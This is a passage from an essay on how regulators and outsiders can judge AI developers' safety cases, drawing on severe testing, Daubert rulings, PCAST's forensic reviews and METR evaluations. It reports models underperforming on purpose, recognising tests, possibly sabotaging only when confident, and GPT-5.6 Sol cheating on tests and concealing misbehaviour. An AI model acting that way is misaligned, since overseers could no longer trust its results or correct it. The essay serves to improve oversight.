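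Requirements about form can also exclude good arguments of an unfamiliar kind. The chess company would fail most checklists. It could add the missing parts, but they would mostly be padding, and a regulator that demanded them would teach companies to write the long, empty reports that Haddon-Cave criticized after the Nimrod crash.

I think a check of form is worth having if the regulator uses it only to return documents, calls them incomplete rather than unsafe, and lets developers explain why an item doesn't apply. The regulator still has to assess the quality of the evidence before approving anything.

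### Severe testing

The philosopher Deborah Mayo starts from Popper but develops an account of when evidence supports a claim. On this account, a test result supports a claim only if it fits the claim and the test would probably have given a less favourable result if the claim were false. Mayo calls such a test severe, and its severity is the probability that it would give a less favourable result if the claim were false.

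Mayo thinks this is close to what Popper wanted. In *Popper on pseudoscience* (2015), a post on her blog Error Statistics, she disputes Pigliucci's view that Popper would have to count astrology as a science because it is logically falsifiable. Logical falsifiability was never enough for Popper. Pigliucci's own list of Popper's conclusions includes the rule that confirming evidence counts only when it comes from a serious attempt to refute the theory.

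M solved 6 of its 60 tasks. This result is good evidence that M, prompted as the developer prompted it, would solve fewer than 20% of tasks like these. If M's true success rate were 20%, it would have solved more than 6 of the 60 about 97% of the time, assuming the tasks are independent, so the claim has passed a severe test. The claim that M would solve fewer than 12% has not, because a model with a true rate of 12% would have solved more than 6 only about 59% of the time.

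By this standard, Anthropic's staff survey was a very weak test of the claim that the risk was low, because its lowest answer option covered everything up to 50%.

A Bayesian critic can object that severity ignores how plausible the claim was before the test. The thorough test of M had a severity of 95%, but it left the reviewer who had presumed M dangerous only 68% confident that M lacked the skill. Someone could easily mistake the 95% for how confident the reviewer should be.

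Mayo's defenders can answer that a developer and a regulator may never agree on the starting probability but can agree on how often a test misses a capable model. That makes severity a good thing to require from a developer. The regulator still needs a starting probability when it decides, and if it presumes the system is unsafe, it has already chosen a sceptical one.

### Can an outsider judge severity?

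An outsider can do some of the review with ordinary statistics and access to the developer's records. Suppose the developer wrote ten versions of the thorough test and reported only the lowest score. If the versions are independent and each misses a capable model 5% of the time, a capable M would get at least one low score about 40% of the time, so the severity falls from 95% to about 60%. A reviewer who knows nothing about language models can still ask for a log of every test the developer ran.

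The claim "M lacks the skill" could be false in several ways, and a test that is severe against one may be useless against another.

| How the claim could be false | Would the developer's test probably have revealed it? |
|---|---|
| M has the skill and uses it when asked | Yes |
| M has the skill but needs a search tool or many attempts | No, because the developer tried neither |
| M has the skill but fails on purpose | Perhaps, if training on demonstrations brings the skill out |
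| M fails on paper but could help someone at a laboratory bench | No, because all sixty tasks are on paper |

Once someone has written this table, a lawyer or an accountant could use it to question the developer about each row. Writing the first column requires knowing how models behave, and anyone who leaves out a row will think the test was more severe than it was. A regulator can reduce this danger by publishing the table and inviting people who test models to add rows.

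The developer can check the second column by running its test on models known to have the skill. If the test detects the skill in nineteen of twenty models, the estimated severity is 95%, though with so few models the true figure could plausibly be as low as 75%. An outsider can follow that count, but even 75% may be too high for M if M is better at recognising tests than any of the twenty, and the reviewer would have to ask someone who knows the models whether it is.

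## How well have courts applied scientific standards without scientific training?

In 1993, the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* made federal trial judges responsible for deciding whether expert evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. Few judges are scientists, but they have since had to question experts about the quality of their tests, using general criteria the Court gave them. Their record is some evidence of how well laypeople can apply such criteria.

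### The Daubert factors

In *Daubert*, two families claimed that Merrell Dow's morning-sickness drug, Bendectin, had caused their children's birth defects. Many judges at the time used a test from 1923, under which scientific evidence was admissible if the relevant scientific community generally accepted it. That test leaves the decision to practitioners, as the philosophers whom Lakatos called elitists would have wanted. The Supreme Court kept general acceptance as one factor and added others:

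- Can people test the theory or method, and have they done so?
- Has it gone through peer review and publication?
- What is its known or potential error rate?
- Do standards control how people use it?
- Does the relevant scientific community generally accept it?

Koehler (2019) calls this guidance "sensible, but vague". A judge still has to decide how low an error rate should be, and Koehler advises judges to look to the broader scientific community for help.

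Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in part, feared the ruling would require judges to become "amateur scientists". He also admitted that he didn't know what it meant for a theory's scientific status to depend on its falsifiability, the criterion Judge Overton had used against creation science in Arkansas.

The philosopher Susan Haack thought the Court was confused. The majority cited Karl Popper and Carl Hempel together, although they disagreed about whether evidence can ever confirm a theory. Popper thought it could not, so his philosophy is an odd source for a test of reliability. Haack also objected that the Court treated "scientific" as if it meant "reliable", although some science is bad and some reliable knowledge comes from outside science. Her criticism weakens the case for falsifiability as a test more than the case for the error rate, because an error rate directly measures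 a method's reliability.

In *Kumho Tire Co., Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court held that judges may also apply the *Daubert* factors to engineers and other experts who are not scientists. A tyre had blown out, and an analyst called Carlson blamed a defect. According to the Court, he looked at the tyre, felt it, and checked for four signs that its owner had misused it. If he found fewer than two, he concluded that the tyre was defective. An appeals court had exempted him from *Daubert* because he relied on skill and experience. People who elicit abilities from AI models could ask for the same exemption.

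The justices let the trial judge exclude Carlson's testimony. He couldn't say whether the tyre had travelled 10,000 miles or 50,000, which would worry even a reader who knew nothing about tyres. The Court added that general acceptance in a field doesn't help if the field itself is unreliable, citing astrology as an example, much as Lakatos had done. But it also wanted experts to be as rigorous in court as in their own field, so part of the standard still came from practitioners.

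Some judges continued to leave doubts about an expert's methods for the jury to weigh. A committee spent six years on an amendment to the federal rule on expert testimony (Capra, *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, 2024). Since December 2023, the side that calls an expert has had to show that the testimony is "more likely than not" to meet the rule's requirements. These include sufficient facts, reliable methods, and an opinion that reflects a reliable application of those methods (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses*, 2023). The developer also bears the burden in a safety case, but "more likely than not" would be a very low standard for a claim about catastrophe.

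The same committee has considered a new Rule 707, which would apply these standards to machine-generated evidence. In May 2026 it revised the proposal but did not yet recommend adopting it (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

### Can judges recognise a flawed study?

Gatowski and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the Gatekeepers*, surveyed 400 state judges and found that only 5% clearly understood falsifiability and 4% error rates. According to Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors on valid and reliable*, the survey also found that 91% of the judges thought gatekeeping was an appropriate role for them, but only 52% thought their education had prepared them for it.

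A judge who can't define falsifiability might still notice that Carlson didn't know how far the tyre had travelled. *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations* (Kovera and McAuliff, 2000) reports an experiment on whether judges notice flaws in a study. Judges in Florida read about an expert's study for a workplace harassment case. The study was either sound or had one of three flaws: no control group, a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result), or a researcher whose expectations could have influenced the participants. The experimenters also varied whether a peer-reviewed journal had published the study.

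Only 17% of the judges would have admitted the evidence, and neither the study's quality nor peer review affected their decisions. Most would have excluded even the sound study, which separates good evidence from bad no better than admitting everything would. Judges with scientific training rated the sound study higher than other judges did, and the confounded study lower, but their training did not help them with the missing control group or the researcher's expectations.

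A later experiment by Jacqueline Austin Chorn and Kovera, which Palo Alto University summarises, had a similar result with a different kind of evidence. The researchers asked 111 judges whether they would admit a psychologist's intelligence test of someone involved in a lawsuit. In one version, the test was highly reliable, meaning it gave consistent results, and the psychologist had no expectation about the score. In the others, the psychologist expected a particular score or the test was less reliable. Judges admitted the flawed evidence about as often as the sound evidence, but this time they admitted both at high rates.

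With about 37 judges per version, the experiment would probably have detected a fall in admissions from 80% to 50%, but it had only about a 30% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 65%. The judges may therefore have noticed the flaws a little, but probably not enough to protect a jury.

The judges in these experiments read short summaries. Judges in a real case also hear from lawyers, but that may not help much. *Making Science Clear in Court*, Kovera's overview of her research from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that 95% of lawyers would have asked the judge to exclude the harassment study, whatever its quality. If a lawyer objects to almost everything, the judge learns little from an objection. Readers could likewise learn little from a dissent against an OpenAI safety case if the colleague who writes it would object to almost any case.

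Mock jurors did somewhat better with help. Cross-examination helped them recognise a missing control group, but not an unreliable test or one that measured the wrong thing. A second expert usually made them doubt both experts. The exception was an expert who used a visual demonstration to explain each flaw and how it undermined the conclusion. This somewhat supports structured counter-cases like those Barrett and colleagues wrote against Google DeepMind's safety case, although nobody has run the experiment with safety cases.

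More training might help judges too. In a survey by the Center for Statistics and Applications in Forensic Evidence (CSAFE, 2025), judges with more forensic training reported excluding more evidence. But judges who already distrust such evidence may seek out more training, and the judges in Florida showed that it is possible to exclude a lot of evidence without identifying the bad studies. The surveyed judges also underestimated the error rates of most forensic methods, but by much less than laypeople, lawyers and even some forensic practitioners did, so outsiders can estimate a method's error rate better than some insiders.

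### How scientists tested forensic evidence

Forensic examiners compare marks from a crime scene, such as fingerprints or scratches on a bullet, with marks from a suspect or a suspect's gun. Courts accepted many of these comparisons for decades before DNA testing showed how often they were wrong. By 2016, DNA testing had cleared 342 people after conviction, many in cases with faulty forensic testimony. In 2002, the FBI found that in 9 of 80 hair matches its examiners had made under a microscope, the hairs came from different people.

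In 2009 the US National Research Council concluded that much forensic evidence reached trials without any meaningful scientific validation. President Obama later asked his science advisers, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), what else scientists could do. A geneticist led PCAST's working group, which included a physicist, two computer scientists and a geologist but no forensic examiner. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), the group's report, is probably the best example of outsiders judging an expert practice by a standard of their own.

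The advisers distinguished whether a method can be reliable at all from whether a particular examiner has used it reliably, and they wanted measured error rates for both. In a black-box study, researchers give many examiners pairs of marks whose true source the researchers know, and count the mistakes. An outsider can count these mistakes without understanding how examiners decide, even if Polanyi is right that experts can't fully put their skill into words.

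Many examiners thought that training and experience were enough. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit had testified to an error rate of one in 11 million cases, because the FBI knew of only one mistake. But examiners rarely learn the right answer in real cases, so they can be wrong for years without finding out. An AI company that has never noticed its tests missing a dangerous ability is in much the same position, unless it has checked for such misses.

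The advisers also found a circular definition, which a careful reader could have spotted without any experience of examining bullets. An association of firearms examiners said that two marks have a common origin if they are in "sufficient agreement". It defined sufficient agreement as agreement so close that it is a practical impossibility for a different tool to have made the mark. When the advisers raised the problem, the FBI Laboratory replied that practical impossibility is the certainty that exists when there is sufficient agreement.

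| Method | Evidence available in 2016 | PCAST's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| DNA from one person or a simple mixture | Researchers had tested each step | Valid, though laboratories make mistakes |
| Fingerprints | Two suitable studies | Valid, but with more errors than jurors would expect |
| Firearms | One suitable study, with about 1 error in 66 | Not yet enough evidence |
| Matching a print to one particular shoe | No suitable study | Not valid |
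| Bite marks | No suitable study, and error rates typically above 10% in weaker ones | Far from valid, with poor prospects |

Bite-mark examiners couldn't even agree consistently on whether an injury was a human bite.

### The fingerprint figures

In the larger fingerprint study, which FBI scientists and their collaborators published in 2011, 169 examiners each compared 100 pairs of prints. They wrongly declared a match in 6 of 3,628 comparisons between prints from different people, or about 1 in 604. Allowing for chance, PCAST said the true rate could be as high as 1 in 306. In a study by the Miami-Dade police, examiners made 42 such errors in 995 comparisons that reached a conclusion, or about 1 in 24, and the true rate could be as high as 1 in 18.

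The Miami-Dade researchers thought that 35 of the 42 errors might have been clerical. Without those 35, the upper limit would fall to 1 in 73. PCAST refused to remove them after the fact, which seems right, since a clerical error could also send someone to prison.

Suppose 1,000 people could equally well have left a print, and an examiner matches it to the defendant. Suppose also that examiners recognise 92.5% of true matches, as they did in the FBI study. If the false positive rate were 1 in 11 million, as in the old claim, the defendant would almost certainly be the source. At a rate of 1 in 306, the probability is only about 22%, and at 1 in 18 it is under 2%. There may be other evidence against the defendant, but a jury that thinks fingerprints are infallible may not examine it closely.

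Even these studies may understate the errors. Better examiners are more likely to volunteer, and people often perform differently when they know someone is testing them. PCAST therefore wanted laboratories to slip test samples into ordinary casework, as the Houston Forensic Science Center had begun to do for some examiners. The president of the leading testing firm had said publicly, "Easy tests are favored by the community." An AI developer that chooses its own tests has a similar incentive to choose easy ones, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

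### The Justice Department's objections

The Justice Department, whose prosecutors use forensic evidence, published three objections to PCAST's report in January 2021. It said that the standards of measurement science don't apply because examiners compare features by eye and do not measure them. It also said that PCAST was wrong to insist on a single set of criteria for experiments because methods can be validated in more than one accepted way. Finally, it said that no single error rate holds for every laboratory, examiner and case.

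The point about measurement does not seem important. A fingerprint comparison has a right answer whether or not it is called a measurement, so researchers can count examiners' errors. The objection to a single set of criteria is more reasonable, since a sensible study might depart from PCAST's design. But the department would still have to show that some other study had measured how often examiners are wrong.

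The department is right that error rates vary, as the gap between 1 in 604 and 1 in 24 shows. That variation is a reason to measure more error rates and to test individual examiners, as PCAST recommended. Doctors report the error rates of medical tests even though the rates don't fit each patient perfectly. In June 2021, Democracy Forward's *Request for Correction Under the Information Quality Act* (2021), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, asked the department to retract its statement.

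PCAST had wanted an agency with no stake in the outcome to evaluate forensic methods, and proposed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2023 NIST published its own review of bite-mark analysis and likewise found that the method lacked a sufficient scientific basis. Not all practitioners resisted the new standard. The FBI Laboratory ran the best fingerprint study, and PCAST praised it for doing so.

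### What did the courts do?

Several courts used PCAST's report to limit what firearms examiners could say about the source of a bullet, as even the Justice Department acknowledged. Capra, who advised the committee on evidence rules, also became convinced by the report that something had to be done about forensic testimony. The committee decided not to write detailed requirements for forensic methods, partly because it would have needed extensive help from scientists, according to Open Casebook.

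Many other judges carried on much as before. *Up to the Courts*, a 2018 article, describes courts and leading scientists as still in conflict over forensic evidence. It quotes a judge who had asked an expert for the error rate of his method. The expert said it was zero, because every case in which he had testified had ended in a conviction.

The judge in that story asked the right question and could see that the answer was absurd. John Butler, a forensic scientist at NIST, puts the question more simply in Physics Today's *Courtroom forensic evidence often lacks scientific validity, report finds* (2016): "Do you have data to support your claims?" Anyone can ask that and tell when an expert has no data at all, but judging whether the data are good takes more training, as the experiments with flawed studies suggest.

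Error rates had been among the *Daubert* factors since 1993, but nobody published a study designed to measure them for fingerprints until 2011. For most of the years between, judges admitted fingerprint evidence without a measured error rate. They didn't need scientific training to notice that it was missing, so a lack of training can't be the whole explanation. Excluding evidence that courts had accepted for a century would have disrupted many prosecutions. An AI regulator might be similarly reluctant to reject a kind of argument that every leading company uses.

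Courts can achieve a lot when they refuse to admit unreliable evidence. Early DNA laboratories had no consistent rules for deciding whether two samples matched, and in 1989 a New York court ruled such evidence inadmissible. Scientists from inside and outside forensics then worked together to make the method reliable. The court had to be willing to exclude the evidence until someone fixed DNA testing, but it didn't have to know how to fix it.

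The forensic reviews therefore support the idea that a practice can be judged by a standard independent of it, though laypeople cannot apply that standard unaided. Geneticists and physicists could judge fingerprint examiners without having the examiners' skill or accepting their assessment of themselves. They relied on studies run by others and on their own training to tell good studies from poor ones. Judges who had the same general criteria but no data did much worse.

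### How do safety cases differ?

Researchers can test fingerprint examiners on prints known to come from different people, but nobody can assemble a few thousand AI models, half of them known to cause a catastrophe, and count how many a safety case reviewer approves. The nearest equivalent is to run a developer's test on models known to have the skill it looks for, and the result wouldn't directly measure the risk of catastrophe in M's top claim.

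A fingerprint comparison is also the same kind of task every time, whereas a safety case combines tests, forecasts, safeguards and judgements about attackers. An error rate for one of these parts doesn't apply to the others. PCAST could validate simple DNA analysis by checking each step because laboratory protocols define the steps precisely. Few steps in a safety case are so well defined.

The forensic reforms were also slow, with fourteen years between the National Research Council's report and the amended rule of evidence. Fingerprints did not change in that time, but a developer may replace its best model within months. A study as slow as those of fingerprints could therefore describe a model that nobody uses any more.

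Judges also have a more limited job than an AI regulator would. A judge who admits weak evidence can hope that the other side will expose it and the jury will discount it, though the experiments suggest that this often fails. A regulator who accepts a weak safety case may be the last person to check it, and may have heard only from the developer.

In other ways a regulator should find the work easier. A trial judge may hear about tyres one month and birth defects the next, and has little time to study either. A regulator could hire statisticians and model testers, and would see the same kinds of argument repeatedly. It could also refuse to read M's safety case until the developer had measured how often its tests fail to identify a capable model. Judges could have done roughly the same in 1993 by excluding fingerprint evidence until examiners had measured their error rate.

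## Which judgements need knowledge that only practitioners have?

A regulator that hires its own staff has to decide what they need to know. If they must be able to build frontier models, nearly all the candidates will come from a few companies. The regulator can choose from many more people if its staff only need to understand what model builders say and notice when an answer is weak. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, of Cardiff University, have studied whether people can acquire that understanding without learning to do the work.

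### Talking like a physicist

Collins and Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about it competently. Collins had spent decades among physicists who look for gravitational waves. He couldn't do their calculations, contribute to their papers or help build their apparatus, but he could discuss the work so well that, according to Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, he realised he could almost pass as one of them.

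Collins tested this with an imitation game, modelled on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, and Collins and a different physicist from the field each answered them. Nine researchers in the field then compared the answers without knowing who had written which. Seven couldn't tell which was the physicist, and the other two chose Collins.

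In later games, colour-blind people often passed as having normal colour vision, but people without perfect pitch mostly failed to pass as having it. Colour-blind people have heard others talk about colour all their lives, while few of us spend much time with people who have perfect pitch. Fluency seems to require long contact, so a regulator couldn't expect to gain it from a two-week course. Still, Collins points out that peer reviewers and managers of technical projects often judge work they couldn't do themselves.

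Critics such as Ribeiro and Lima reply that all deep understanding depends on practice. Even if they are wrong, the game tested only whether Collins sounded like a physicist. Nobody asked him to decide whether a detector that had found nothing was working properly. Someone who learns a field by talking to its practitioners may also pick up their blind spots.

### The experimenter's regress

Collins found a harder problem in the same field. In 1969 the American physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. A good detector would find waves only if strong enough waves existed. Nobody knew whether they did, so nobody could tell from the results alone whose detectors were good.

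Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. Scientists usually avoid it because they know what success looks like. For example, Collins had studied people building a new type of laser, who knew theirs worked when the beam could vaporise concrete.

By the mid-1970s most physicists had rejected Weber's claim. Collins thought that the experiments could not have forced them to, and that they had also relied on judgements about one another's competence. The philosopher Allan Franklin replied that they had good scientific reasons to reject it. Weber had reported simultaneous signals from his own detector and one in Rochester, but the clocks for the two recordings were about four hours apart. When physicists put artificial pulses into the detectors, Weber's method of analysis also missed pulses that his critics' method detected. Weber answered that real waves might not resemble the artificial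 pulses.

Franklin seems right that the dispute wasn't arbitrary. An accountant with the records could have caught the clock error, but only someone who knew the physics could judge whether the artificial pulses were realistic.

### When a model fails a test

The regress also affects inability arguments. M, the imaginary AI model, solved 6 of its 60 tasks. This is evidence that M lacks the skill only if the developer's elicitation brought out what M can do, which is what the developer was trying to find out.

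If M corrects a difficult laboratory protocol, anyone who can check the answer knows that M has the skill, however strange the prompt was. Only failures are ambiguous, and the evidence for inability consists mostly of failures. Outsiders can therefore refute an inability argument much more easily than they can confirm one.

A skilled tester reads the records of M's failed attempts and may notice that M misread an instruction, gave up early or couldn't use a tool. The tester fixes the problem and tries again. Deciding when to stop depends on having seen how much such fixes helped other models, and much of that experience may be what Polanyi called tacit knowledge.

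Some of this knowledge can still be written down. A developer can report how long its testers worked and how the score changed. If successive rounds scored 3, 5, 6, 6 and 6, the testers had probably got what they could from their approach. If the scores were 1, 3 and 6 when the money ran out, they probably hadn't. Anyone can read such a record, but a plateau may only mean that this team had run out of ideas, and the outside tester who gave M a search tool and twenty attempts at each task got a score of 38.

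Calibration helps here as it did with Weber. Gravitational-wave physicists later developed a demanding version of it. In September 2010 a few of them secretly added a false signal to their detectors' data. Their colleagues found the signal, drafted a paper about it, and didn't learn that it was false until March 2011. An AI developer could have its testers examine models without telling them which ones have the skill. Weber's objection would apply to this test too, because M might not resemble those models.

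### When a model recognises the test

Unlike gravitational waves, an AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. In November, researchers writing in METR's *Notes* examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and found that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart.

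Apollo could not complete its assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because the model's awareness of being tested made the results too hard to interpret, according to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three earlier Anthropic models for sabotage of safety research and found none. But it warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that AISI's method might not catch this.

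A clean result therefore has at least two explanations. METR (2026) reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's new model GPT-5.6 Sol openly cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR found this somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed worse tendencies. It said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection.

Most outsiders would probably take fewer incidents as good news. METR's reasoning makes sense to someone who knows how companies train and monitor their models, but it is also risky, because an evaluator who treats both good and bad behaviour as support for the same conclusion can, like Adler, explain any case. A layperson should ask evaluators, as well as developers, what result would change their minds. METR says that testing a model before release can't show whether models are merely getting better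 at evading the monitoring, and that finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

### A measurement that METR did not trust

METR also tried to measure how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was. It uses a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, at which a model succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. Cheating here means exploiting a fault in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

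| How METR treated attempts to cheat | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what its tasks can reliably measure |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Leaving out the cheating also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

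A reader needs no training to see that the estimate depends heavily on how METR counts cheating. Deciding which count is right is harder. A customer who wants honest work should treat cheating as failure. Someone worried about danger may not want to, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR also thinks the prompts and the exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats, and judging that effect takes experience with such tests.

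METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores from OpenAI. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no model in the family reaches even the lower of the company's two thresholds for AI self-improvement. The two conclusions are compatible, but their agreement is weaker evidence because METR used OpenAI's scores. OpenAI could also have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR says it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

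### What the laboratories don't know either

Developers' experts often don't know how to interpret these results, so a regulator can't always defer to them. Benzinga (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic said its most concrete tests of AI research ability had begun to "saturate", meaning that they no longer captured improvements, and lowered its confidence in its own assessment. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 had run from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein, quoted by Understanding AI, called the measurement "extremely noisy".

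Experience of the work doesn't guarantee good judgement about it. In a 2025 trial by Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Afterwards they estimated that AI had shortened the work by 20%. AI had in fact lengthened it by 19%, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Machine learning specialists had predicted that AI would shorten the work by 38%, and economists had predicted 39%.

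Those programmers used the tools of early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's models. When METR tried a newer version of the experiment, some participants chose tasks to avoid working without AI. One said, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed" (METR, 2026). If participants hold back the tasks on which they most want AI's help, the experiment will probably understate how much AI helps.

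A regulator that defers to a laboratory on this sort of question gets an informed guess. Even if it is the best guess available, the regulator shouldn't treat it as knowledge that the laboratory has but can't explain.

### When the obstacle is access

Sometimes outsiders have the skill but can't see the evidence. On 5 November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This matters for safety because faster research leaves less time to notice and deal with new dangers.

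METR's staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 key staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's index of test scores, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

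METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a great deal of uncertainty. A university researcher could not check that figure, because Anthropic had the right to redact any private information and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledged the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. The redactions were a much worse problem than in METR's study of four companies that spring, when METR could state that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where it said so.

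Access affected what METR could find. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 times, and METR's was higher because it included unreleased models. METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data. It found that the public版 version understated the acceleration overall, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

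Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote "We redacted a lot" in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but a much weaker one against showing it in confidence to a second team, which could check METR's reading without giving competitors anything. thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

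A second team might not settle the matter, since researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret some of the evidence. But it could find mistakes, and it might agree with METR about which evidence was weak. For example, Anthropic's staff had estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these estimates very little weight, partly because staff had put little effort into their answers. As with Anthropic's earlier survey, a social scientist who saw the polls could have raised the same doubts.

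The remedy depends on what an outsider is missing:

| Judgement | What an outsider mainly lacks | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| How much does GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depend on the treatment of cheating? | Nothing, because METR published all three estimates | Reading them |
| How much of Anthropic's acceleration comes from AI? | The redacted evidence | A legal right to see it |
| Did the testers bring out what a model can do? | Experience of testing models | Hiring people who have it |
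| Would the model behave the same way if it didn't recognise the test? | Knowledge that practitioners don't have either | More research |

### Choosing which expert to believe

When practitioners have relevant knowledge and disagree, a layperson has to choose between them. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence for making that choice: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, how other people rate their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. Elizabeth Anderson, also a philosopher, argued in 2011 that people with an ordinary education and access to the internet could make such a choice about climate change. She proposed that they check the experts' qualifications, honesty and willingness to answer criticism, then look for a consensus among those who pass.

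Goldman thought a layperson who can't follow an argument can still notice which expert answers the other's objections. In AI this works reasonably well when the exchange is public. Anyone could see that Anthropic had no good answer to METR's complaint that it had counted a missing survey response as a no. But some experts are simply better at debate, and a company can leave an objection unanswered by saying the answer is confidential.

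Approval from several experts is stronger evidence when they reason independently. Suppose an expert approves 80% of sound safety cases and 20% of unsound ones. If a safety case has an even chance of being sound, one approval raises the chance to 80%. Five approvals from experts who reason independently raise it to 99.9%, but if four of the five just follow the first, it stays at 80%. Goldman's example of such dependence is a guru with devoted followers. AI experts aren't followers in that sense, but many have worked at the same few companies and rely on the same tests, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. McCandlish's remark that many of METR's conclusions matched his own adds only a little support for those conclusions, because both had drawn on Anthropic's data.

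Anderson ranks leading researchers who are active in the field above people with only a general scientific education, but she also treats a conflict of interest as a reason for doubt. In frontier AI, these criteria conflict because many of the leading researchers work for developers. Excluding everyone with a connection to a developer would rule out most of the people who know how to elicit abilities from the newest models. Even METR, which takes no payment for its evaluations, uses access and computing credits that companies provide, as its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses.

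It can also be hard to tell which conclusion someone's interests favour. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's study appeared, and evidence of very fast progress might attract investors or alarm regulators. But a developer gains little by saying that its own safety tests have stopped working, so Anthropic's admission about saturation is more credible than a reassurance would be.

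Track records are probably the best of Goldman's five sources of evidence for an outsider. In his example, a layperson can't follow an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse but can look at the sky on the predicted day. Outsiders can check some AI predictions in the same way. If a tester says that a model can't do a harmless task and somebody gets the model to do it six months later, the tester was plainly wrong. Predictions about the pace of research are less clear-cut. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt, the critic of safety cases, had expected research to go only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. Both expectations now look too low, but the evidence against them comes from a study whose best data the public can't see. Nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes.

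Anderson's example, climate change, was much easier for a layperson to judge. Thousands of climate scientists work at universities and public agencies with no stake in the oil industry, and they overwhelmingly agree that people are warming the planet. No comparable body of independent experts exists to judge whether a new model's low score is believable, and METR's own team disagreed about the acceleration at Anthropic. An outsider who applies Anderson's criteria conscientiously may find nobody who meets them all.

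### Specialists on both sides

Another option is to have specialists argue opposite sides before a non-specialist. In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution, later known as the science court, to settle technical disputes that bear on public policy. Scientists would argue each side and question one another. Kantrowitz wanted the judges to be experienced scientists from outside the disputed field, who would rule on the facts and leave the policy to politicians. Such judges would have been much better prepared than the mock jurors, who usually came to doubt both experts.

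The main advantage for AI is that the opposing specialist knows which objections to raise. Someone who tests models for a living will ask whether M gave up early or recognised the test, which a lay official may never think to do. The counter-cases that outside engineers wrote against Google DeepMind's safety case show how to put such objections in writing. But the opposing specialist needs the same access as the developer's specialist, because otherwise the developer can win by citing evidence that nobody else has seen.

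Argument alone may also never break the experimenter's circle, in which the critic calls the elicitation poor, the developer calls it thorough, and the official can't tell who is right. But a success is much easier to recognise than a thorough failure, so the official can give the critic M and a month to raise the score. If the critic gets 38 of 60, the developer has to explain the result. A technical dispute may follow about whether the score came from the search tool, but it would at least be about something the model had done.

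If the critic also fails to get a higher score, the low score becomes more credible, especially if the critic stood to gain by succeeding. But the critic's failure adds little evidence if the critic tends to miss the same things as the developer's testers. The critic should come from a different background and be free to use different methods. Such critics are hard to find because so few people outside the laboratories do this work.

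The arrangement helps least with questions that neither specialist can answer. If both admit that they don't know whether M behaves differently when it detects a test, hearing them argue won't settle the question. The official would learn that the doubt is justified and that the developer hasn't resolved it.

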